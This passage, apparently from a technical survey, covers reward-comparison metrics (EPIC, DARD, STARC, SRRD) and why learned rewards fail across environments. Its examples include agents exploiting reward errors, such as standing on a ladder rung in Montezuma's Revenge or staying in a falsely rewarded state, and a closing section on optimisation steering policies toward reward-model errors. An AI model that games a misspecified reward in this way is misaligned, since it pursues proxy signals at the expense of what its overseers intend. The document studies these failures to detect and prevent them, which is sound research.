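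A wrong model can also hide an error completely. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that may never predict a collision because its training data contains few. Two rewards that differ only on collisions may then have a distance of zero. If the comparison sample itself contains collisions, the distance still reflects the difference, because the formula's first term is the reward of the sampled transition.

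### When neighbouring rewards are nearly equal

DARD failed in PointMaze, where the regression reward had a DARD distance of 0.195 on random behaviour and 0.480 on expert behaviour. A distance of 0.480 corresponds to a correlation of 0.54. The EPIC distances for the same reward were 0.015 on random behaviour and 0.034 on expert behaviour.

The formula shows why. If a reward depends only on the current state, so that R(s, a, s′) = f(s), most of the terms cancel and leave

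$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=\gamma\big(f(s')-\mathbb{E}[f(S')]\big)$$

This compares the state the agent reached with the others it could have reached in one step. In a large area where every state has the same reward, the canonical value is 0 except near the edges, whether that reward is 1 or 0.

In a maze with short steps, neighbouring states have nearly equal rewards. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 across the maze but only 0.01 among neighbours, and the learned reward has an independent error of 0.01 in each state. The correlation between learned and true rewards is then above 0.999 across the maze but only about 0.7 among neighbours. This is range restriction again, but the distance's formula causes it, so a broader sample doesn't help.

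Wulfe and colleagues tested this explanation by making each PointMaze step five times longer. The DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048, much closer to EPIC's. They had also lengthened the steps in Reacher and added the goal bonus to make neighbouring rewards differ more, so the Reacher results come from a task adapted to suit DARD. Another reason PointMaze suits EPIC is that its true reward doesn't depend on the next state, so the learned rewards mostly ignore it too, and impossible next states do little harm.

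### Redistribution over next states

Skalse and colleagues agree that a distance should take the dynamics into account, but they criticize how DARD does it. The last term of DARD's canonical form depends on s and s′ together, whereas a potential depends on a single state, so the canonical form may favour different policies from the original reward. Impossible transitions can also still affect the distance. In their example, an agent moves around a loop of three states whatever it does. Two rewards that are zero on the loop but differ elsewhere have a positive DARD distance, even though all policies are equally good under both. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for DARD.

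DARD and EPIC both ignore potential shaping and positive scaling. Once the dynamics are fixed, a third change also makes no difference to which policies are better. Two rewards differ by redistribution over next states if every action in every state has the same expected reward under both:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim T(s,a)}[R_1(s,a,S')]=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim T(s,a)}[R_2(s,a,S')]$$

Suppose the kitchen robot drives forward on a wet floor, and nine times in ten it passes the table safely, but otherwise it slides into the table. The true reward is 0 for passing and −10 for sliding. A learned reward that gives −1 in both cases has the same expected value, so every policy has the same expected return under both rewards. Changing the reward of an impossible transition is also redistribution, because it has probability zero.

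Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier proof that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when shaping, positive scaling and redistribution can turn one into the other.

### STARC

They build a family of distances on this result, called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). Computing one takes three steps:

1. Canonicalize each reward, so that rewards that differ by shaping or redistribution become identical.
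2. Normalize each canonical form by dividing it by its size, which removes positive scaling.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

For the first step, one option is a formula called value-adjusted levelling (VAL). It needs a fixed policy π, such as choosing actions at random. Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the expected return from state s under that policy. Then

$$C_V(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim T(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]-V^\pi(s)$$

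This quantity, called the advantage, is how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Because the formula averages over the possible next states, impossible transitions have no effect.

In the three-place kitchen, where every move is possible and always succeeds, a random policy has an expected return of 2/3 from every place under R. The canonical value is therefore 2/3 for moves to the shelf and −1/3 for all other moves, as in EPIC. VAL and EPIC give different results when some moves are impossible or have uncertain outcomes.

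The second and third steps can use various norms. The ordinary Euclidean norm, called L2, gives a distance between 0 and 2. If π chooses all actions with equal probability, the canonical values average zero in each state, and the distance is

$$d=\sqrt{2-2\rho}$$

where ρ is Pearson's correlation between the two canonical forms with equal weight on every state and action. This version of STARC is therefore twice a Pearson distance between advantages.

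### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if a small value guarantees low regret. Suppose training replaces policy $\pi_1$ with $\pi_2$, and $\pi_2$ is at least as good under the learned reward. Soundness means that there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and all such pairs of policies,

$$G_R(\pi_1)-G_R(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\big(\max_\pi G_R(\pi)-\min_\pi G_R(\pi)\big)\,d(R,\hat R)$$

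The left side is the true return lost in the replacement, and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. The policies don't have to be optimal, which is useful because training rarely finds an optimal one.

Completeness is the converse, meaning that a large distance guarantees that something can go wrong. There must be a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with $G_{\hat R}(\pi_2)\ge G_{\hat R}(\pi_1)$ satisfies

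$$G_R(\pi_1)-G_R(\pi_2)\;\ge\;L\,\big(\max_\pi G_R(\pi)-\min_\pi G_R(\pi)\big)\,d(R,\hat R)$$

Skalse and colleagues add the condition that two rewards must have a distance of zero if each makes all policies equally good. They prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete when there are finitely many states and actions. The theorems establish that U and L exist in each environment, but not that they are close to 1. Without their values, one can't tell how much regret a distance of 0.1 implies.

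EPIC has a regret bound but is not sound, which sounds contradictory. Take a canonical reward R with mean 0 and variance 1 over all pairs of states. Add a term X that never affects behaviour in this environment, for example because it comes from rewards for impossible transitions. Let X have mean 0 and variance 100 and be uncorrelated with R. Now compare R + X with −R + X. They rank policies in opposite orders, but their correlation is

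$$\rho=\frac{100-1}{100+1}=0.98$$

and the EPIC distance is 0.0995. A larger X brings the distance as close to zero as one likes, while the regret stays as large as it can be.

The regret bound still holds because it multiplies the distance by the norm of the true reward. Here the norm is √101 ≈ 10.05, so the product is 1, and it stays 1 however large X becomes. In EPIC's defense, the two rewards may be similar in an environment where the transitions behind X are possible.

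That reply doesn't work for another of Skalse and colleagues' examples. Suppose only one action in one state earns a reward, and that action has two possible outcomes. One reward function gives 1 for the first outcome and 0.1 for the second, and the other gives the reverse. Whatever the probabilities of the two outcomes, the action has a positive expected reward under both functions, and everything else has zero. The two functions therefore rank policies identically in every environment, yet their EPIC distance is positive.

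### A test in random environments

The study of 49,152 reward pairs compared 223 ways of measuring distance, built from different canonical forms and norms. Each of its 192 environments had 32 states, four actions and random dynamics. In each, the researchers drew 16 pairs of random rewards and moved from the first reward of each pair to the second in 16 equal steps, to get similar rewards as well as unrelated ones. They measured how much return the best policy for one reward loses when the other is the true reward, as a share of the range of possible returns, and averaged the losses in both directions.

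The table gives the correlation between distance and regret for three norms. L1 sums absolute values instead of squares, and weighted L2 weights each transition by its probability under the dynamics.

| Canonical form | L2 | Weighted L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.597 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.814 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.824 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.800 |
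| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

STARC has the highest correlation under all three norms. Under L2, more than half of its lead over EPIC disappears if EPIC gives impossible transitions no weight. In these environments, only about five of the 32 next states have a non-negligible chance of following any given action, so unweighted EPIC mostly compares rewards on transitions that almost never happen.

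The test may still favor EPIC. Moving gradually from one reward to another changes the rewards of possible and impossible transitions together, so the difference on impossible transitions helps predict the difference on possible ones. But a learned reward can be accurate on every possible transition and wrong on all the others, as in Bouncing Balls.

The theorems don't show which distance works best in practice. Among the distances that meet the STARC definition, the correlation with regret ranges from 0.707 to 0.873, depending on the norms. The highest correlation in the study, 0.876, is for a version of VAL that doesn't meet the definition because it skips the averaging over next states.

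Larger environments cause another problem, because researchers have to estimate $V^\pi$ and the norms from samples. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the actual distance is 0. On the scale from 0 to 2, 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of 0.60. They think errors accumulate instead of cancelling because the estimate sums absolute values. Short time steps may contribute too, because a single action then changes the return so little that small errors in $V^\pi$ can outweigh its effect.

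The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly. The estimated distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The method can therefore help researchers choose the best of several learned rewards, but a researcher who got 0.9 for a single reward couldn't tell whether it was perfect.

### Comparing rewards from few transitions

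*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* also objects that estimating $V^\pi$ for STARC requires repeated computation that can take about as long as learning a policy. Avoiding policy learning was the main reason for comparing rewards directly. The paper instead uses only averages of sampled rewards and handles cases where most transitions are missing.

Data usually lacks some of the transitions that EPIC averages over. On a 10 × 10 grid, for example, an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of the 10,000 or more. If the researcher has only recorded rewards and no function to compute the others, the usual estimate of EPIC adds up those rewards and divides by the full number of transitions, which in effect counts every missing reward as zero.

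The paper demonstrates the effect of missing transitions in an example with eight states and a reward of 1 everywhere, altered by shaping with random potentials of up to 20. The canonical value should always be about 0. Over 1,000 simulations, the estimate's standard deviation was 0 with every transition present, 2.84 with a third of them missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

The proposed Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses next states that actually follow in the data, as DARD does, but also keeps an average over the whole sample, as EPIC does. This combination alone would leave some of the potential behind, so the formula has four more terms to cancel it. If m(X, Y) is the average reward for moving from X to Y with a random action, the canonical form is

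$$\begin{aligned}C(R)(s,a,s')={}&R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s',S_1)-m(s,S_2)-\gamma\,m(S_3,S_4)\\&+\gamma^2\,m(S_1,S_5)-\gamma\,m(S_2,S_6)+\gamma\,m(S_3,S_6)-\gamma^2\,m(S_4,S_5)\end{aligned}$$

$S_1$ contains the states that follow s′, and $S_2$ those that follow s. $S_3$ contains all the starting states in the sample, and $S_4$ the states that follow them. $S_5$ and $S_6$ contain the states that follow those in $S_1$ and $S_2$, respectively. Only the last two terms pair states that may never follow each other. The data still contain some of the transitions these terms need, because the states in $S_1$ are also in $S_4$, and those in $S_2$, which excludes final states, are also in $S_3$.

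A theorem bounds the potential that remains when those mismatched transitions are missing but all the others are present. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the relative error is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error in every case. The error measure also divides by the number of terms in each method's formula, which favours SRRD because its formula has eight terms and the others have four.

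The experiments give better support. The researchers sampled rewards from a true reward and a shaped copy of it, on a 20 × 20 grid and in a version of Bouncing Balls. The correct distance between the two is 0, and SRRD approached it with fewer samples than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, fewer than 10% of all transitions were available, and EPIC did almost no better than a correlation that doesn't correct for shaping.

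They also used the distances to identify which of several agents had produced a set of rewards, by finding the most similar examples. The tests covered seven domains, including the game StarCraft II and hospital records, with four sources of rewards in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. Its average lead over EPIC was 5.5 percentage points for hand-written rewards but 3.2 for rewards learned from behaviour, perhaps because SRRD removes only potential shaping, which may explain less of the variation among learned rewards. Telling agents apart is a different task from predicting regret, which these experiments didn't measure.

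### When the deployment dynamics are unknown

Skalse and colleagues don't consider STARC's dependence on the dynamics a serious limitation, because VAL needs only samples of transitions, and an evaluator who wants to use a reward in a new environment can take the samples there. This works if the evaluator has access to the new environment, or an accurate simulator of it, in advance, but it doesn't help a company whose robots will work in thousands of kitchens it has never seen.

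EPIC doesn't require the evaluator to specify the environment, but it relies on the learned reward's values for transitions unlike any in its training data. A small distance under broad coverage limits the regret in every environment, and Skalse and colleagues extend that bound from optimal policies to any pair of policies. A large distance is hard to interpret because it may come from a serious error or from meaningless values for impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting.

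A DARD or STARC distance applies only to the dynamics used to calculate it. On the wet floor, the learned reward of −1 for driving past the table is at a STARC distance of 0 from the true reward. Suppose the robot can also take a detour, which has a reward of −0.5 under both reward functions. Both then favour the detour. On a dry floor, where the robot slides only once in a hundred times, driving past the table has an expected true reward of −0.1, so the direct route is better. A robot trained on the learned reward still takes the detour, and an evaluator could not have predicted this error from the wet-floor distance alone.

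If there are only a few plausible environments, the evaluator can compute a STARC distance in each. Each environment requires its own set of samples and two value functions, and environments outside the list remain untested. The distances are not strictly comparable, since each environment has its own constant U, but a large distance in any of them is a reason to look more closely.

Assuming fixed dynamics is easier to justify for a system already in use. Wulfe and colleagues suggest comparing each retrained reward with the previous version, which has worked in deployment, and inspecting the transitions where the two differ before replacing the old version.

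## Why a learned reward can match the true one in one environment and not in another

A learned reward is a fixed function once training ends. Its correlation with the true reward can still change when a robot moves to a new kitchen, because the new kitchen produces different transitions or makes the same transitions look different.

| Change | In the kitchen | What happens to the learned reward |
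|---|---|---|
| New layout or starting position | The shelf hangs on another wall | The robot reaches states that were rare or absent in the training data |
| New dynamics | The floor is wet | The same action in the same state leads somewhere else |
| New appearance | The tiles have another colour | The reward model gets a different input for the same situation |

Whether a change to the environment introduces new states or new dynamics depends on what the state includes. Moving a wall, for example, introduces new states if the state includes the position of every wall, but new dynamics if it includes only the robot's position, as in PointMaze.

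Fu, Luo and Levine write on the AIRL website that judging a learned reward only by results in its training environment is like "testing on your training set".

### Path and Cliff

Gleave and colleagues illustrate the problem with two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a grid of three rows and three columns. If every move succeeds, the best policy under both is to walk along the middle row. Cliff gives a penalty of 1 for the top row and 4 for falling off the bottom. When the floor is slippery enough, the best policy under Cliff is to walk along the top row despite the penalty, so the two reward functions no longer have the same best policy.

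If each penalty is a one-time deduction and a robot on the middle row falls with probability p, the top row is better under Cliff when 4p > 1. A slippery floor therefore separates the rewards when it causes a fall on more than one walk in four.

A person who demonstrates the task on a dry floor walks along the middle row whichever reward they have in mind, so more demonstrations on that floor don't help identify the reward. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85. This distance shows that the rewards differ, but not on which floors the difference matters.

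### Rewards that fit the same demonstrations

Path and Cliff are only two of the rewards that fit the dry-floor demonstrations. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, start from a formula for all the rewards that explain a given policy π. It assumes a demonstrator who usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones, with probabilities that depend on how much worse they are. For a reward that doesn't change over time, the formula is

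$$R(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+\nu(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim T(s,a)}[\nu(S')]$$

where ν can be any function of the state. Each choice of ν gives a reward that explains the demonstrations perfectly, so there are infinitely many. Shehab and colleagues narrow them down with assumptions about the true reward, for example that it switches as rarely as possible over time or depends on as few features as possible. This helps only if the assumption is true.

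The last two terms look like potential shaping with −ν as the potential, except that the expectation uses the training dynamics T. So once the dynamics change, the terms no longer cancel along a trajectory.

In the three-place kitchen with shaped reward R′ and γ = 0.5, a learned reward might depend on the robot's place and action but not on where it ends up. This makes no difference in the training kitchen, where every move succeeds. But suppose an obstacle blocks the way from the door to the shelf, so that a robot that heads for the shelf stays at the door. The learned reward is still 2 for each attempt, so trying forever has a learned return of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, while going round by the table has a learned return of only 2 − 1 = 1. The robot therefore keeps driving into the obstacle and earns a true return of 0, when the detour would have earned 1.

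STARC measures the correlation between the advantages under the learned and true rewards. With a random policy and equal weight on every state and action, this correlation falls from 1 to 0.43. If the learned reward took the next state as an input, the robot would get 0 for ending up back at the door and would take the detour.

### When demonstrations determine the reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed AIRL to avoid this failure. They call a learned reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered. The network that tells the expert from the generator has two parts:

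$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The term h is meant to absorb any shaping, and only g is kept as the reward. The main theorem is that if g depends only on the state and explains the demonstrator's policy in one environment, it is disentangled for all dynamics. In deterministic environments, g equals the true reward up to a constant.

One of the theorem's several premises is that the true reward depends only on the state. Many rewards don't, such as one that penalizes the kitchen robot for using too much power or for jolting the dish. A state-only model can't represent such a penalty, so it has to account for the demonstrator's gentle driving in some other way.

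The learned reward must also reproduce the demonstrator's exact action probabilities. A demonstrator who always takes the best action shows which action is best, but not by how much. The demonstrator and the learning algorithm must also treat randomness the same way. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the demonstrator simply maximizes return, but the policy trained alongside the reward gets a bonus for varied behaviour, the learned reward contains an additional term. This term depends on the demonstrator's policy, and therefore on the dynamics of the training environment. The paper recommends learning the reward with an algorithm that has no such bonus, and using the bonus only when training a policy in the new environment. In the setting of Fu and colleagues, the demonstrator and the trained policy both have the bonus,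 so the additional term cancels.

The remaining premise, about the environment, is Fu and colleagues' requirement that all states be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Zhang and colleagues object with a three-state example. From the middle state, the agent moves to each of the three with probability 1/3, and once it reaches either of the other two, it stays there. All three states are linked, but the reward need not be determined. Zhang and colleagues instead propose that the matrix P − I must have rank one less than the number of states, where P contains the transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy and I is the identity matrix. They acknowledge that nobody can check this condition if the dynamics are unknown, but they expect real environments to satisfy it.

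But their condition isn't enough either. An environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does satisfies it, yet demonstrations there reveal nothing about the reward. The problem is that P averages over actions, and what identifies a reward is the difference between actions. From the formula of Shehab and colleagues, two state-only rewards explain the same policy if and only if some function f satisfies

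$$\hat R(s)-R(s)=f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim T(s,a)}[f(S')]\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected value of f at the next state must be the same for every action in a given state. If only constant functions have this property, demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant. This is true in the three-state example if the one-third probabilities come from an agent choosing its destination at random, but not if every action has the same random outcome, because then f doesn't have to be constant.

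Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. Potential shaping is a counterexample when rewards can take the next state as an input.

The theorem describes an exact solution, which training may not find. In PointMaze, policies trained on the state-only AIRL reward performed badly even in the maze where the reward was learned.

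### What a second environment adds

Demonstrations from a second environment rule out rewards that fit the first by accident. In the kitchen where the way is blocked, the demonstrator goes around by the table. Under the learned reward above, they would drive into the obstacle, so that reward doesn't fit both sets of demonstrations. In general, a learned reward that depends on states and actions fits both sets only if its difference from the true reward has the form f(s) − γE[f(S′)] under each environment's dynamics, possibly with a different f for each.

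A second environment can be necessary even if people give unlimited feedback in the first. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Comparing two trajectories constrains the weights only through the difference in their feature totals. If a second environment allows differences that no combination of differences from the first can produce, some wrong set of weights agrees with all possible feedback from the first environment but not with feedback from the second.

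Suppose the kitchen's owner cares only about noise, so the true reward is −1 per unit of noise. The training kitchen is tiled, and each metre the robot drives on tile makes one unit of noise. A learned reward of −1 per metre therefore matches the true reward on every trajectory there. A second kitchen is partly carpeted, and the robot is silent on carpet. If the distances driven on tile and carpet are independent across trajectories and have equal standard deviations, the correlation between the true and learned returns drops from 1 to 0.71. If the carpet distance has three times the standard deviation of the tile distance, the correlation drops to 0.32. A robot that maximises the learned reward will choose 4 metres of tile over a detour with 1 metre of tile and 6 of carpet because the tile route is shorter, even though it makes 4 units of noise and the detour makes 1.

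A learned reward can transfer between two environments in only one direction. Larian and colleagues show two small grids with the same features and the same true reward. Every reward that fits all the optimal demonstrations in the first grid also fits those in the second, but not the other way round. So a reward learned in the first grid works in both, while one learned in the second may fail in the first. Similarly, a robot that learned in the kitchen with carpet would have no trouble on tiles.

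### Mistaking value for reward

A learned reward can also go wrong because the learning method makes a wrong assumption about how people compare behavior. A person who compares two clips may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. The usual method assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips, so it learns to reward the position itself.

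Suppose the shelf is now in a pantry. The true reward is 3 for putting the dish on the shelf, 1 for putting it on the counter and 0 for everything else. The learned reward is the same except that it also gives 2 for reaching the pantry door, because people preferred clips in which the robot got there. Each episode lasts at most two moves, and γ = 1.

| What the robot does | True return | Learned return |
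|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the dish on the counter | 1 | 1 |
| Goes to the pantry door, then the shelf | 3 | 5 |
| Goes to the pantry door, finds it locked | 0 | 2 |

In the training kitchen the pantry is open, so only the first three trajectories are possible. Across these three, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.99 and rank the trajectories in the same order, and the robot puts the dish on the shelf. If somebody locks the pantry, the last trajectory replaces the third and the correlation drops to 0. The best policy is now to use the counter, but the robot goes to the locked door.

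*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses this kind of error by modelling a person who judges a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its last state. Value here means the future reward that an optimal policy would collect from that state, relative to the average. Suppose people compare single transitions that start in the same state. The reward of the starting state cancels, leaving the difference in value between the two end states. The learner assumes that this is a difference in reward, so with unlimited data and enough comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Longer clips contain more real reward, so the reward learned from them is a mixture of reward and value.

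A learned reward that includes even a small share of value can lead to a very bad policy. In Marklund and colleagues' main example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε per step and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state. They prove that if the learned reward includes any fixed share of value, however small, then for large enough M and small enough ε, the policy that maximizes the learned reward is to stay in the intermediate state forever. That policy earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

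For example, suppose M = 100, ε = 0.01, and the learned reward is correct except at the intermediate state, where it gives 5.

| Policy | True average reward | Learned average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving towards the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

The agent performs as badly as possible even though the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.999 when the three states are weighted equally. The correlation is 0.998 when the states are weighted by how often the best policy visits them.

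By a condition in the paper's proofs, staying is the best policy under this learned reward only if ε is below about 0.053. When ε is larger, the agent can leave the common state more easily and the same learned reward leads to the optimal policy, so a test in an environment with ε = 0.1 would not reveal the problem.

The theorem covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the agent can rarely revisit the most rewarding states and can easily stay in a promising but unrewarding one. Their example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent has to use a ladder to get a key. Completing the level ends the game, but the agent can stand on the top rung indefinitely. It did so with the learned reward of Ibarz and colleagues. Marklund and colleagues ran no new experiments, and how much value people mix into their judgements outside video games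 is an open question.

Value does no harm if it enters the reward as a potential, but it can also enter as an advantage. Marklund and colleagues mention earlier work in which the learned reward was the advantage of each action under the optimal policy. This reward preserves the optimal policy only in the environment where it was learned. Fu and colleagues call the advantage heavily entangled, because it rewards each action according to what was optimal under the training dynamics. In the kitchen with the locked pantry, it would still reward going to the pantry door.

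### Features that only accompany the reward

In the noise example, distance and noise always rose together. In most real data, features usually but not always accompany the reward, so enough data could in principle separate them. But separating them may barely improve the model's fit. If distance and noise have a correlation of 0.99 in the training kitchen, a model that uses only distance also has a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward, and learning about noise can raise that by at most 0.01. New trajectories from the same kitchen give the same 0.99. Researchers call this causal confusion, because the model relies on a feature that correlates with the reward but isn't what people care about.

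A change in the environment's appearance is especially risky for models that learn from images, because they can use anything visible to predict reward. If the dish reached its shelf mostly in recordings made in the evening, when the lamp was on, the model may learn to reward lamplight. It would then fail in a kitchen where the lamp is always on, even though the shelves, floor and robot are the same.

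The opposite error is to ignore a feature that didn't matter during training but matters in the new environment. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a robot that passes over a stove. While the stove is cold, the robot's distance from it is irrelevant, and the data correctly indicate no penalty for being close. When the stove is hot, the owner still prefers safety over speed to the same degree, but the distance now has more effect on safety.

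Their method learns the two things separately. It first asks people which of two states better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove, or whether both do so equally. It then learns how to weigh the adjusted features from ordinary comparisons. With simulated users and a simulated robot arm, the method needed a tenth as many ordinary comparisons as earlier methods to reach the same accuracy, measured as the share of pairs of states that the learned reward puts in the right order. With only 5 to 10 ordinary comparisons, it was up to 15% more accurate than those methods. The robot always works at the same table, with the laptop, stove and person in fixed positions, so the experiment tests changes in heat or in how full a cup is, but not new rooms. Someone also has to know in advance which features might matter.

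### Reward models on unseen game levels

Few projects have set out to measure how the correlation itself holds up in new environments. Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick, in *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, tried to do so at the 2020 AI Safety Camp, a programme for early-career researchers. They used Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically, and chose four games:

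- Coinrun, where the player collects a coin at the end of the level.
- Fruitbot, where the player eats fruit and loses points for other items.
- Starpilot, a shooting game.
- Bigfish, where a fish grows by eating smaller ones.

For each game they recorded 2,000 demonstrations, each on a different level. Each came from an agent saved at a random point during its training, so the quality ranged from poor to good. They set aside 500 demonstrations for testing and trained reward models on between 9 and 1,000 of the others, with five runs for each number. Their learning method, T-REX, uses only which of two demonstrations scored higher overall. It takes snippets from both and trains the model to give a higher reward to the one from the better demonstration.

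The models picked the better of two snippets with decent accuracy, but their correlations with the true reward were "a mess", in the researchers' words, and some were highly negative. New policies trained on the learned rewards did very poorly. The project page has placeholders instead of plots of correlation and accuracy, so it doesn't give the correlations for each game or trajectory.

A likely explanation is that the models learned little more than that later moments are better. Over the course of a demonstration, the learned reward was negative at the start and rose later on. Lateness is a useful clue if better players survive longer, and using it doesn't require any knowledge of coins or fruit.

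A small example shows how such a reward could produce these results. Suppose the learned reward is the time step number, and we compare it with the true rewards in three short demonstrations.

| Demonstration | True rewards | Learned rewards | Correlation within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit early, long survival | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −0.89 |
| Fruit early, short survival | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | −1 |
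| Coin at the end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.77 |

The learned reward ranks the two fruit demonstrations correctly, with returns of 10 and 3, even though it is negatively correlated with the true reward within each. In the coin game, the same learned reward has a correlation of 0.77 with the true reward.

Makiievskyi and colleagues suspected that the model used the backgrounds to infer how much time had passed in levels it had not seen before, because Procgen has a fixed number of backgrounds and reuses them across levels. They had not tested this by removing the backgrounds. If they were right, the model relied on backgrounds that happened to appear in both the training and test levels, and it would do even worse in a game with new ones.

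Training on the snippets' true rewards, which normally wouldn't be available, produced much better models. One error remained in Fruitbot, where the learned reward rose when the player ate fruit but didn't fall when the player hit a harmful item. The data may have contained too few examples of this, since trained agents mostly avoid harmful items, but the training set already included poor players, and adding more of them in preliminary experiments didn't help. A reward with this error would track the true one well on levels with few harmful items and badly on levels with many.

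The project doesn't establish that new levels caused the low correlations. The researchers planned to train on a fixed sequence of levels for comparison but had no solid results, and they didn't rule out a mistake in their code. They also couldn't get EPIC to work with their models. The project is better evidence that a reward model can choose well between snippets for the wrong reason.

### Learning one reward from several environments

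If a single environment leaves the reward ambiguous, which others should one add? Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment where uncertainty about the reward would cost the most. They keep a probability P(R) for each candidate reward. For an environment T and a policy π, the expected regret is

$$\text{Regret}(T,P,\pi)=\sum_R P(R)\,\big[V^*(T,R)-V(T,R,\pi)\big]$$

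where V is the expected return of π and V* is the best possible return. For each environment they find the policy with the lowest expected regret, then pick the environment where even that policy has the highest. An expert demonstrates the task there, the probabilities change, and the process repeats.

In their example, γ = 0.9 and the two candidate rewards have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In the first maze, one policy is optimal under both rewards, so the regret is 0 and a demonstration would reveal nothing useful. In the second maze, the best compromise is to follow the likelier reward. If the other reward is the true one, this policy earns nothing, while the best policy would have earned 0.9¹². The regret is 0.3 × 0.9¹², or about 0.085 (their slides give 0.06), and they choose the second maze because its regret is higher. Applying this rule to Path and Cliff would mean choosing a slippery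 floor over a dry one.

They combined the rule with AIRL and compared the combination with AIRL alone on randomly chosen environments and on a single fixed one. The table gives scores in new test environments, where higher is better. The last row shows behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions without learning a reward.

| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
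| AIRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behaviour cloning | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Using several environments instead of one clearly helped on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Random environments did slightly better there than carefully chosen ones, although the differences are within the reported uncertainty. Choosing environments carefully helped most in the maze. On Swimmer, copying the expert worked far better than any learned reward, perhaps because the same movements worked in all the test environments. These are scores of trained policies, so a reward could score higher because it is better or only because it is easier to learn from.

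Larian and colleagues found a larger benefit from choosing layouts and feedback carefully. They generated 50 layouts with the same true reward and held out 10 of them for testing. One set consisted of 6 × 6 grids. In the other, the agent had to reach a goal without touching lava, with penalties for each step, for distance from the goal, and for touching or being next to lava. Their algorithm first picks the layouts whose possible feedback constrains the weights in the most new ways, then picks the most informative feedback within them. The learned rewards had zero regret on the held-out grids and almost none on the held-out lava layouts. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to higher regret throughout.

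Careful and random choice used similar numbers of layouts, averaging 4.3 and 5.2 respectively for demonstrations on the grids, so the benefit of careful choice came mainly from which layouts and feedback the algorithm picked. The type of feedback also mattered. On the lava layouts, randomly chosen comparisons were less useful than emergency stops, because two random trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch lava, while people press the stop button just before the agent touches it.

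These results show what is possible under ideal conditions. The teacher knows the true reward and the dynamics of every training layout, never makes a mistake, and uses the same reward features as the learner. The held-out layouts also come from the same generator as the training ones, whereas a family's kitchen may contain something that none of the 50 layouts had, such as a carpet.

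## What optimization does to the correlation

The agreement between two rewards can break down even if the environment stays the same, because a policy in training changes its own behaviour. A high correlation invites the following argument:

1. The learned reward correlates strongly with the true reward on the behaviour observed so far.
2. The trained policy has a higher learned return than the policy that produced this behaviour.
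3. Therefore the trained policy also has a higher true return.

The conclusion follows only if the learned return rose because of what the learned reward has in common with the true reward, and not because of the learned reward's errors. Training makes this less likely. If two transitions have the same true reward but the learned reward overrates one, training steers the policy towards that one.

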